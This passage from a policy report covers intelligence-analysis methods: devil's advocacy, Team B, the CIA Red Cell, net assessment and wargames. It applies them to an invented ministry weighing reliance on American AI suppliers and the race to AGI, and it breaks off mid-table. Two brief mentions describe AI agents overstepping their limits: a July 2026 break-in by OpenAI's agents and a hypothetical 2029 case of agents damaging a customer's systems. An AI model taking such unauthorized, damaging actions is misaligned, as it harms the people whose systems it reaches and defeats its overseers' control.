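Other experiments have had mixed results. Artner and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing greatly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. They also cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote the standard textbook on the techniques, respond that intelligence agencies don't use scenarios to predict. That is a fair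 response as long as the people who read a scenario know it isn't meant as a prediction.

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Tetlock made two broader objections in 2018. The first is that a bias can run in either direction, but a technique usually pushes analysts in only one. Most of the techniques encourage doubt, which helps overconfident analysts but makes underconfident ones worse, and an earlier study by Mandel and Alan Barnes found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. The second objection is that the techniques neglect noise, meaning inconsistency between judgments that ought to agree. Splitting a problem into many steps creates more places for analysts to differ. The ministry could measure this inconsistency with little effort by giving two teams the same key assumptions check and comparing their lists.

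Defenders of the techniques value them for more than accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, stresses that they force analysts to spell out their reasoning and examine other explanations. Artner and colleagues add that readers can then substitute their own assumptions and see whether the conclusion still holds. They compare intelligence analysts to football scouts, whose job is to help a coach understand and beat the other team, not to predict the score.

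Structured techniques can make an analyst's reasoning transparent, and for scenarios this may matter more than any gain in accuracy, since nobody can score a scenario for accuracy. But readers benefit only if the paper shows how the technique was used. In the RAND sample from 2013, most of the papers with scenarios didn't explain how the analysts had developed them or what would show that one was becoming more likely. Artner and colleagues also leave open whether seeing the parts of an argument helps officials make better use of it, and nobody has shown that it does.

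### Adding probabilities

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, RAND, May 2026) proposes combining structured techniques with forecasting. Analysts would keep using scenarios, red team analysis and the other techniques, and add numerical probabilities and carefully worded questions. Perry World House (2022) had already recommended that American agencies state likelihoods as percentages and write forecasts into their guidelines for analysts.

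Agencies may find this harder than it sounds. They had already struggled to incorporate crowd forecasts into their analysis, according to *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Analysts also disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Many outside experts think probabilities draw attention away from plausible futures that look less likely today. Some analysts reply that officials deserve to know which future the agency expects. One CIA paper in the RAND review named a most likely course and two alternatives, which seems a sensible compromise.

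*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus, turns the same idea into a procedure. A team writes scenarios, breaks them into drivers and observable signals, and rewrites the signals as questions that will have a clear answer by a certain date. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers. The team then uses the results to update the scenarios, and reconsiders the scenarios when an answer contradicts an important assumption.

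Analysts using this procedure favor questions whose answers could change a decision. The ministry might ask whether any American supplier will add the suspension clause to its contracts before the end of 2028. Suppose its forecasters put the chance of that at 10 percent. They estimate the chance of a restriction on allied access at 50 percent if the clause is added and about 11 percent if it isn't, which is consistent with their original estimate of 15 percent. If the ministry would start building at 40 percent, the question is worth asking because a yes would raise the estimate above that threshold. A question about which company will top a benchmark next year probably isn't worth asking, because any answer would leave the estimate close to 15 percent.

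Hickman and her colleagues have applied the approach to AI. They used Metaculus's AI software to map forecasting questions about how the field will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products. That map and the lists of assumptions in RAND's AGI scenarios are among the few public examples of structured techniques applied to frontier AI, and both come from outside government. Intelligence agencies may well be doing similar work in secret, but outsiders couldn't check the reasoning that the techniques are supposed to reveal.

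## Red cells and devil's advocacy

Analysts who check their own assumptions can overlook the ones they all share, so agencies sometimes assign the job of disagreeing to somebody else. A red cell is a group with that assignment, but officials use the name loosely. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, notes that the American intelligence law of 2004 treated "red team analysis" as a common name for all alternative analysis. Four different practices go by these names:

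| Practice | What the challengers do | Example from the invented ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | Argue against the accepted view, whether or not they believe the argument | An official makes the case that the ministry doesn't need the newest models |
| Red teaming | Think as the adversary would | A team plans how a rival's spies could reach the ministry's files through a supplier |
| Competing teams | Judge the same evidence separately | Two teams study the same contracts and usage records, and each recommends building or relying on suppliers |
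| Standing red cell | Write deliberately contrary papers as their regular work | A small office sends the minister a paper each month on something the staff considers settled |

AI developers also use "red teaming" to mean testing a model for faults, which is a different activity.

A good example of devil's advocacy is a paper sent to the director of central intelligence in 1986, during the Iran-Iraq War. It argued that an Iranian victory would make Tehran more moderate and bring Saudi Arabia closer to the United States, when most observers thought such a victory would threaten American interests.

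### A proposal from 1974

American intelligence agencies had considered making such challenges routine after they failed to warn of the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Two days before the war began, their joint watch report still called major hostilities unlikely. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus, and his staff spent most of 1974 asking managers how it might work.

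Most of the managers disliked the idea. Some said that a person playing a role drifts toward extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, thought the challenge should come before a paper went out, so that it could help the analysts. He wanted a challenger who didn't share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the current intelligence, because he thought a fresh perspective would matter more than expertise.

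The staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any real effect. In February 1975, General Samuel Wilson sent Colby a compromise in which a senior officer would serve as devil's advocate, but normally only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

### Team B

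The best-known experiment with competing teams began with the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers that believed official estimates understated Soviet progress in strategic weapons. Colby put the board off in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to a trial in 1976. The agencies' analysts, who were already writing that year's estimate, became Team A. Three outside groups, together called Team B, examined the same data on Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives.

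The two technical groups did useful work, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The group on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, did less well. Its members all came from one end of the spectrum of opinion, which in the committee's view "predetermined" the outcome. They also spent much of their time criticizing old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed they would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders. Someone then leaked details to the press.

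Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes Paul Warnke, an arms control official, who complained that the panel's members had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* partly accepts the panel's criticism, although the agency was its target. It calls the charge that intelligence consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic", but agrees that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet thinking. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), a sympathetic introduction to the Pipes report, holds that some of the faults the group identified still weaken American assessments.

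The Senate committee did not try to decide whose estimates were right. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate. He recalled that past estimates had said the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that it was unlikely to exceed that number by much. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that the point was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with those estimates.

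Moynihan's argument is a good defense of devil's advocacy but a poor one of competing teams, because competing teams are useful only if each could reach either conclusion. If the ministry asks a second team of people who distrust Washington whether to build its own computing capacity, the minister will learn very little from their advice to build. The same people could still write a valuable list of weaknesses in the case for relying on suppliers, as long as the minister knows they were asked only for weaknesses.

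### The CIA Red Cell

George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, created the CIA Red Cell within two days of the September 11, 2001, attacks. Marchio reports that its papers were meant to provoke thought, not to serve as authoritative assessments. TIME's *Failures of Intelligence* describes a dozen "free thinkers" who imagined ways that Osama bin Laden might strike. The title of one of their papers, "View from the Cave", suggests that they also practiced red teaming in the sense of thinking like the adversary.

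Tenet wanted people "willing to take their analysis to a whole new zip code", according to The CyberWire's *The Red Cell*. But most of the cell's members were analysts from the CIA's analytical directorate, Clement notes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration*. They probably knew which assumptions their colleagues relied on, but had learned the trade from the same people.

Readers who understand that the Red Cell writes to provoke thought won't mistake its papers for the agency's judgment, which avoids one of Team B's problems. But the unit is hard to evaluate, because a paper meant only to make people think can't really be wrong, and outsiders seldom learn whether a secret paper changed anyone's mind.

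### Assigned and authentic dissent

Experiments give some support to devil's advocacy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk add, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, that groups do better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice.

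The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her first experiment. Participants sat at a table in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favored less than $150,000. The experimenters scripted the messages that participants saw from the others, and in some groups one of these "members" argued for a much larger sum. The member's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were the member's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

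Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, but those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position, even though the technique is meant to make people question it.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the number and quality of solutions people suggested to a management problem. It compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. Sincere dissent was more effective than all three, including the advocate who believed the argument but had been asked to make it. One possible reason is that people engage less seriously with someone they can't hope to persuade.

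*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar difference among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to stop members from looking mainly for information that supported their favorite option.

These results don't contradict Schwenk's, since an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. Nemeth also measured thoughts and ideas, not whether a group reached the right decision. That is arguably the better measure for scenario teams, which need ideas more than decisions.

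But sincere dissent can do harm that a short experiment with strangers won't reveal. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles and found that disagreement over strategy among top managers did more harm than good, damaging their relationships and the way they exchanged information. The ministry could reduce this risk by asking for written dissent before a meeting. An official who already doubts the plan should present her doubts as her own opinion, not as devil's advocate. The ministry should assign that role only when nobody disagrees.

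### A challenge to the ministry's plan

Suppose that nobody at the ministry questions its need for the newest models. A devil's advocate might send the minister this memo:

> Our security staff take 14 months to approve a model for secret work, so our analysts already use models more than a year old, and nobody has shown that their reports suffer. Yet our plans assume losing access to the newest models would be a disaster. If Washington made allies wait 12 months for each new model but let us test it during that time, our analysts would get it no later than they do now. If we had to wait before testing, they would get it 26 months after release. Before we pay for a data center, we should ask for the right to test early and a guarantee that older models will keep running. This advice is wrong if a rival could use a new model to break into our systems within those 14 months.

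The memo challenges the team's "bad" rating for relying on suppliers in Priority Customers, where allies get older models. Its argument doesn't apply to Catching Up, where suppliers cancel their contracts. The objection in its last sentence is also serious, because the ministry needs up-to-date defenses even if its analysts can manage with old software. Still, the memo identifies a contract term that costs little and could save a year, which the staff would have had no reason to look for while they assumed that any delay was intolerable.

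*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, similarly argues that the American military needs models that are tested and suited to their tasks more than it needs the best ones. It adds that certification can take over a year.

### Does the first state to AGI win for good?

The ministry's decision also depends on a common belief in Washington that the first state to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage over every other. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how superintelligence might do this, either by providing a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems or by speeding up science and industry so much that rivals never recover. If American officials expect this, they have a strong reason to keep the newest systems from allies.

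In *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026), Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, argues that the race is really several contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, the technologies that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese firms about 10 percent, but Kahl thinks Chinese firms could lead in selling cheaper AI abroad and putting it into machines. He thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric" division in which each country leads in different areas.

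The argument is persuasive about today's AI. Someone who believes in a lasting advantage could reply that AGI would link the contests, because a system that can do an engineer's work could also design better robots and factories. A useful signpost would be whether the countries with the best models start to catch up in manufacturing.

The Cipher Brief goes further than Kahl and denies that any single threshold in AI gives a decisive advantage. It puts the American lead in frontier models at only two to three months. A lead that short matters much less if rivals can catch up, but even three months might be enough if the leader could use that time to do something irreversible.

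The most important irreversible step would be to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects to have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI therefore argues that deterrence is still more important to the AGI race than AGI itself. Speakers in an interview by 80,000 Hours say the leading state could dominate its adversaries if AI undermines deterrence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes that danger seriously. If the winner of one of Kahl's separate contests could decide the rest by force, their separateness would offer little reassurance.

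In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper from April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller argue that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage from advanced AI drives states into an all-out race, which is itself dangerous. Their proposed strategy draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. An adversary would then gain less from a sudden lead, and Washington would have less reason to panic about one.

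Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep its options open, whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. But countermeasures would have to work against weapons that nobody has seen. If AGI could overcome those countermeasures within weeks, a plan to withstand a rival's lead would fail in the case that most worries believers in AGI.

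Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), defines winning differently, as the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. With invented numbers, a country that gains 100 and loses 60 finishes behind one that gains 70 and loses 10. This is a sensible way to compare two economies over decades, but it assumes that the country in front can't use its lead to stop the other from continuing.

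These works all seem to be ordinary arguments, and none is presented as the product of a formal challenge exercise. Kahl wrote a magazine essay, and RAND published both of its papers in a series for "perspectives on timely policy issues". The papers in RAND and Perry World House's collection on the AGI race are individual arguments too. The Day After AGI exercises that Predd and colleagues ran at RAND were formal, but they did not test whether the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

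Nemeth's experiments suggest that informality helps here, because readers can assume Kahl means what he says. But nobody had to answer him. In a formal exercise, an official who believes in a lasting advantage would have to respond to each argument, and the organizers could record which ones the official couldn't rebut.

### Shared sources and filed papers

Challengers usually work from the same information as the people they challenge. The Red Cell drew mainly on the CIA's own staff, and even Team B's outsiders examined the agencies' data. Such challengers can interpret the evidence differently but can't easily discover what the agency never collected. The ministry's devil's advocate wrote that nobody had shown that older models harm the analysts' reports, but perhaps nobody had checked. Asking an allied ministry that approves models faster would provide evidence missing from the ministry's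 own files.

Published challenges can also lack independence. Karl Mueller helped write the Rideout paper and contributed to the collection on the AGI race, and Jackson's paper also came from RAND. A reader who counts these as three independent objections to the race will overestimate how widely security analysts share them.

Officials can also ignore a good challenge if no decision depends on it. In February 1970, Richard Helms, then director of central intelligence, sent the White House a new kind of paper on Soviet strategic weapons, intended for President Nixon. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, called it "an interesting change of pace" but was not required to pass it on and never did.

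The ministry could attach its memo to the supplier contract and require the head of procurement to reply in writing before the minister signs. Even if the head of procurement decided that the right to test early wasn't worth requesting, they would have to explain why. Officials would soon treat this procedure as a formality if they had to follow it for every contract, so the ministry should keep to Wilson's 1975 limits and save it for controversial decisions and those where a mistake would do great harm.

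## Net assessment

Net assessment is a long-term comparison of rivals that looks for asymmetries in their strengths, weaknesses and habits. It is a much slower way to question official judgments than the ministry's devil's advocate, who challenged a single contract. Andrew Marshall, an economist from RAND, developed the practice at the Pentagon, where he ran the Office of Net Assessment from November 1973 to January 2015.

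The Department of Defense (2026) defines the director's job as comparing the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military power with those of other countries or groups of countries. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the office, writes in CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) that Marshall told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom. The staff sent their findings straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that other offices couldn't block or dilute them.

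### Bombers and Soviet air defenses

An analyst who follows Marshall's approach first chooses a competition and compares both sides over decades, because a trend can matter more than the current balance. The analyst then looks for asymmetries, meaning areas where the rivals differ in kind and not just in amount. Next, the analyst studies how the rival's organizations behave. Marshall saw the Soviet Union as a collection of armed services, ministries and design bureaus, each with a budget to protect and habits that were hard to change, rather than as a single calculating mind. Last, the analyst writes a diagnosis of where each side has the advantage and what problems and opportunities are likely to follow, but leaves the choice of policy to the leaders who read it.

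Marshall's best-known Cold War argument was that if the United States kept a credible bomber force, the Soviet Union would probably keep spending money on air defenses that could not threaten American territory. By the 1970s, the United States had dismantled most of its air defenses because it mainly feared missiles, while the Soviet Union still spent heavily on them. The Soviet Union had an enormous border, and its leaders bitterly remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. It had also made air defense a separate service, whose officers had strong reasons to ask for more radars and interceptors.

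Some invented figures show why this mattered. Suppose the United States spends $10 billion on bombers and the Soviet Union responds with $30 billion of air defenses. If the American economy produces $2,000 billion a year and the Soviet economy $1,000 billion, the bombers cost the United States 0.5 percent of its annual output, while the air defenses cost the Soviet Union 3 percent, a share six times as large.

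The real burden was hard to estimate. Marshall had long argued that the CIA's figure for the Soviet Union was too low, and in 1976 the agency roughly doubled it, to between 11 and 13 percent of national output. The CIA had concluded that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had thought, so the same weapons cost the country more. The revision did not change the count of Soviet forces, but it made the outlook for a long competition quite different.

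The bomber argument is persuasive, but nobody can say how much the bombers achieved. The Soviet Union had been building air defenses since the early Cold War and might have kept building them regardless of what the United States did.

### A revolution without a rival

Marshall's office did its most influential work of the early 1990s just after the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet officers had written for years about a "military-technical revolution", in which sensors, computers and precise long-range weapons would let an army find and destroy targets far behind the front. Marshall asked Krepinevich, then an army officer on his staff, to judge whether they were right. In an assessment completed in 1992, Krepinevich concluded that such a revolution was under way and that the 1991 Gulf War had shown only an early form of it.

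He had no single rival to study, so he compared the present with earlier revolutions. In those, armed forces gained an advantage from new technology only if they also turned it into working systems, found new ways to fight with them and reorganized themselves. Britain, for example, had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and an analyst who counted carriers in 1920 would have expected it to stay ahead. But it gave control of naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, which had other priorities, and the American and Japanese navies had overtaken it by the Second World War.

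The emphasis on organizations has held up well, and precision weapons did become central to American warfare. But these weapons were much less useful against insurgents hiding among civilians in Iraq after 2003, which shows that an assessment can be right about one kind of competition without preparing its readers for another.

### Where scenarios come in

In a 1966 RAND paper, *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall complained that tables of troops and weapons don't show what one country's forces could do against another's, which depends on the war. Suppose one alliance has 60 divisions near a border and the other has 40. The smaller alliance might hold its ground if both mobilized on the same day, but lose if it started mobilizing ten days after the other. To interpret the count, the analyst therefore needs a scenario that specifies who attacks, where, and with how much warning.

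Scenarios are useful again after the diagnosis, which identifies what would have to change for the balance to shift. Each of these changes can become the starting point of a scenario. The scenario team then has reasons to believe in its drivers, but this approach takes far longer than an afternoon of brainstorming.

### The United States and China

Two published comparisons of the United States and China in AI resemble net assessments, although neither calls itself one. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, summarizes their essay for *Foreign Affairs* and describes five races. Four are to innovate at the frontier, to bring AI into national security organizations, to bring it into the economy, and to build the technology that other countries rely on. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both sides should want to avoid. Kahl and Mitre think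 the United States may have a narrow lead in the race to innovate and a much weaker position in the others.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) covers seven dimensions: policy, hardware, models and software, energy, finance, socioeconomics, and military and security. It concludes that the United States is ahead overall but that its lead is narrower and more fragile than many people assume. A scorecard shows who leads in each area and which way the advantage is moving. The ratings are the bank's own qualitative judgments, so readers can't recalculate them.

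JPMorganChase has a business interest in the subject. It publishes the report to advise clients, and the conclusion that companies "cannot ignore the geopolitical contest" is good for its advisory business. It also lends to and raises money for American companies, including some that build data centers. The report does mention fears of an investment bubble, which suggests that the bank wasn't only trying to promote AI. The bank has also tested Anthropic's Mythos model, but it says the report uses only public information.

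The table combines the two comparisons and adds a question that Marshall might have asked about each area.

| Area | United States | China | What a count would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Leads in advanced chips, with help from Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Designs competitive chips but can't make enough of them | How much of the installed capacity is in use |
| Talent | Leading laboratories, but cuts to federal research could slow progress | A deep supply of AI engineers | Where the best people choose to work, and whether they can leave |
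| Energy | Needs faster permits for power and data centers | Ahead, and the gap is widening | How long a new data center waits for electricity |
| Adoption | Strong in software, behind in manufacturing | Leads in industrial robots and pushes AI into every sector | Whether firms use what officials tell them to adopt |
| Military integration | Slow procurement and late access to new models | The state can direct commercial technology to the armed forces | Whether military units change how they work |

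The size of the U.S. lead in computing power depends heavily on what an analyst counts. JPMorganChase puts installed data center capacity at 53.7 gigawatts in the United States and 31.9 in China, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. But those figures include data centers that do ordinary work such as hosting websites. Kahl's figures for AI computing alone, given earlier, put the ratio at about 7 to 1. JPMorganChase also cites estimates that as many as 80 percent of China's data centers may be idle, though its source dates from March 2025.

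Idle data centers make sense if China has plenty of electricity and buildings but too few advanced chips. The United States has the opposite problem. The following invented figures show how many data centers each country could equip with chips and how many it could power.

| | Chips for | Power for | Can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| China | 3 | 10 | 3 |

The United States can run twice as many data centers as China, even though adding up their resources gives a close score of 16 to 13. Power for two more data centers would raise the US total to eight, while chips for two more would not help. China would gain from more chips but not from more power. A scorecard that rates hardware and energy separately can't show this, although JPMorganChase explains in its text that energy limits how much hardware a country can use.

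Analysts also have to estimate which shortage will end first. JPMorganChase cites its own research arm's estimate that no Chinese maker of lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, will be a competitive threat to the Dutch company ASML for at least a decade. That is less reassuring for Washington than for ASML's shareholders, because Chinese chipmakers could still use a machine that was too slow and expensive to sell abroad, if Beijing were willing to pay for it.

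The invented ministry can use this diagnosis to watch for its Catching Up scenario, in which a Chinese developer takes the lead. If chips are what hold China back, the ministry should watch the output of Chinese chip factories more closely than monthly model rankings. JPMorganChase includes a similar item in the watchlists after its chapters.

### How institutions absorb AI

Kahl and Mitre worry that American national security agencies buy technology slowly, resist new ways of working and don't get early access to the latest models. The Pentagon has been trying to fix such problems by reorganizing. In late 2021 it merged several earlier projects into a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The office had authority over policy, research and procurement, which the department normally keeps apart (Breaking Defense, 2025). In August 2025, the Pentagon put the office under its head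 of research and engineering to speed up the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* describes a January 2026 memo that made the same official the department's only chief technology officer and abolished three committees.

In June 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a single office for most drones and autonomous systems, including the AI and swarming software that guides them. The budget request for autonomous drone platforms was $53.6 billion. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reports that the new office can order the armed services to move money between programs, but that the largest aircraft programs stay with the services.

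The Pentagon may be removing the obstacles that Kahl and Mitre describe, or its frequent changes in who is in charge of AI may show that it has not worked out how to use the technology. The British carrier story suggests looking at what happens after the reorganization, such as whether units train differently and whether officers who specialize in autonomous systems get promoted. Moving quickly may also weaken independent oversight. C4ISRNET adds that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30, and that it now monitors only 15 of about 110 programs on one fast-track route.

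Evidence about China is thinner. Kahl and Mitre think its policy of "civil-military fusion" gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability. That is the policy's purpose, but Marshall would have wanted to know what Chinese officers and companies do in practice. American auditors and reporters publish the Pentagon's failures, while much of what outsiders know about China comes from official plans. An analyst who compares American practice with Chinese plans will probably overrate China.

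Adoption in the wider economy raises the same problem. JPMorganChase presents rapid adoption as China's main strength and cites Jeff Ding for the general idea that adoption can matter more than invention. But Ding thinks Chinese businesses are slow adopters. A net assessment would have to settle this disagreement, because the two views imply opposite trends in the balance.

Kahl and Mitre also depart from Marshall's method by following each diagnosis with a list of recommendations for the government. Magazine readers expect these, but a reader who dislikes one, such as strict export controls, may reject the diagnosis too.

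### Companies, copying and accidents

Marshall designed his method to compare two governments that controlled their own weapons. American AI developers are private companies, and their interests sometimes conflict with their government's strategy. JPMorganChase reports that leading AI firms have argued in Washington that export and investment restrictions cut the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. Marshall's attention to organizations helps because an analyst can study OpenAI or DeepSeek much as Marshall studied the Soviet air defense service. Assigning a company to one side of the comparison is harder when it wants to sell to both.

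Copying also shortens the life of an advantage. The Soviet Union could not change the length of its border, so Marshall could build an argument on it that would hold for decades. A lead in AI models may last only months if rivals can imitate them. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed many American observers that the gap was much smaller than they had believed. Net assessment is therefore better suited to electricity, chip factories and military institutions, which change slowly, than to the models themselves.

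Accidents are the hardest events to fit into a net assessment. Like the scenario axes built on rivalry, a comparison of two rivals measures who is ahead, so it can miss a disaster that hurts both equally. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 matters to both Beijing and Washington, but it has no natural place in a table with one column for each country.

Practitioners can answer that the method is not limited to two rivals. The Pentagon's definition allows for groups of countries, and Krepinevich's 1992 assessment had no particular opponent. Kahl and Mitre's fifth race also goes beyond a contest between two rivals, since both countries lose if either cuts corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre recommend that the two governments share information about AI incidents, which is close to the purpose of the channel Washington announced in September 2026.

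This answer is fair, but widening the analysis makes the work much harder. Two rivals form only one pair, while ten governments and companies form 45, and comparing each pair on seven dimensions takes 315 comparisons. Each comparison should cover decades and include a study of how the organizations behave. An office with a dozen people can't do that well. It would be more practical to compare the two countries on chips, power and institutions, and to examine accidents with a different method.

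### Checking secret work

The Office of Net Assessment mostly wrote classified studies, some about the world 20 to 30 years ahead. Secrecy lets analysts use intelligence and write frankly about their own side's weaknesses, but it also means outsiders can't tell how often they were right. Krepinevich credits the office with recognizing in the 1990s that China intended to challenge the American-led order, when most of Washington expected it to become a cooperative partner. He may well be right, but former members are more likely to recall the successes, and there is no public list of the failures.

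The office's critics had the same difficulty. In February 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley asked the Pentagon what net assessments it had produced since 2007, and complained of financial waste. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) puts the office's cost at $10 million to $20 million a year, in a defense budget of about $850 billion. Few people have read the papers needed to judge whether that was good value.

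Anyone can criticize public comparisons such as JPMorganChase's, but they are based on less information, since governments and companies have little reason to reveal their progress or their problems. A ministry that writes secret assessments could include a few predictions with specific dates in each one and ask an outsider with a security clearance to score them later. It could also publish the assessments once they are old enough to be harmless.

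### The fate of the office

On March 13, 2025, Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment. His memo reassigned the staff, cancelled the office's research contracts and gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild it in line with Hegseth's priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*.

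Grassley welcomed the decision, while Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it "shortsighted", according to The Independent. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the closure could help China by turning the Pentagon toward short-term priorities. RSIS also saw a political motive, because a Pentagon social media account had accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax".

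The office's later status is less clear. The encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment* says that it was restored with a smaller budget, citing an October 24, 2025 *Washington Post* report headlined "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". But the Department of Defense's June 2026 list of key officials still places the director's post among "Former and Disestablished Positions" and does not mention a restoration. An August 2026 edition has the same entry.

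Both accounts can be true. The list covers senior posts and is, by its own description, not comprehensive, so it could leave out a smaller office whose head no longer advises the secretary directly. That would fit the word "downgrades" in the headline. However, the list records the abolition of the office as well as the post, and includes other changes from as late as October 2025, which weakens this explanation. Most likely, a reduced office exists without the rank that Marshall had.

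Marshall's rank mattered because it let him tell the secretary things other officials would have preferred to keep quiet. Under the January 2026 memo, the chief technology officer advises the secretary on whether the United States is gaining an advantage in the global technology competition. He also sets the department's technical direction and leads its innovation offices, so he is partly judging his own work. If the ministry starts a small net assessment team, it should keep the team out of the computing directorate, which would like to build a data center and so has a stake in the team's findings.

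## Seminar wargames and matrix games

A net assessment can describe how a rival's institutions behave, but the rival doesn't respond to what the analyst writes. In a wargame, people play the decision-makers in an imagined crisis, and each choice can change the situation the other players face. The designer writes the opening and the players' choices determine what happens next, so the record of a game is a scenario in Kahn's sense, a sequence of events with decision points. A second group that starts from the same opening and chooses differently produces a second scenario.

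Seminar games and matrix games are simple forms of wargame that suit subjects like AI, for which nobody has reliable rules for calculating results. In a seminar game, a facilitator leads players in assigned roles through a discussion of a crisis. In a matrix game, players argue about what effects their actions would have, and an umpire's judgment or a dice roll determines the outcome.

### One turn of play

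Suppose the invented ministry wants to rehearse a case its first scenarios left out, in which a supplier stops its service for its own reasons. The designer sets the opening in 2029. An American developer's AI agents have damaged a customer's systems, and the developer has suspended all its models while it investigates.

In a seminar game, the facilitator briefs the players and gives them roles, such as the minister, the head of procurement, the supplier's chief executive and an American official. The players ask questions, argue about what the news means and propose actions. The facilitator draws out quiet players and presses for a decision before time runs out, then describes what happens next. A notetaker records what the players decided and why. The facilitator's account of the results is the weak point, because nobody has to explain why one decision worked and another failed.

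In a matrix game, a player states an action, its result and the reasons it should work. The other players can object, and some umpires limit each side to its three best reasons. According to *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games*, the "matrix" is the players' shared picture of the game world, built from the opening briefing, their background knowledge and every argument that has succeeded so far. It is unrelated to the two-axis matrix.

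The head of procurement might argue that the ministry persuades the supplier to switch last year's model back on so that the ministry's analysts can keep working. Her reason is that the older model had no part in the accident. The American official might object that the supplier needs all its engineers for the investigation.

In this game, an action succeeds if two dice total 7 or more, which happens in 21 of the 36 possible rolls, or 58 percent. The umpire adds 1 to the roll for each accepted argument in favor and subtracts 1 for each accepted objection.

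| Umpire's ruling | Roll needed | Ways to succeed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
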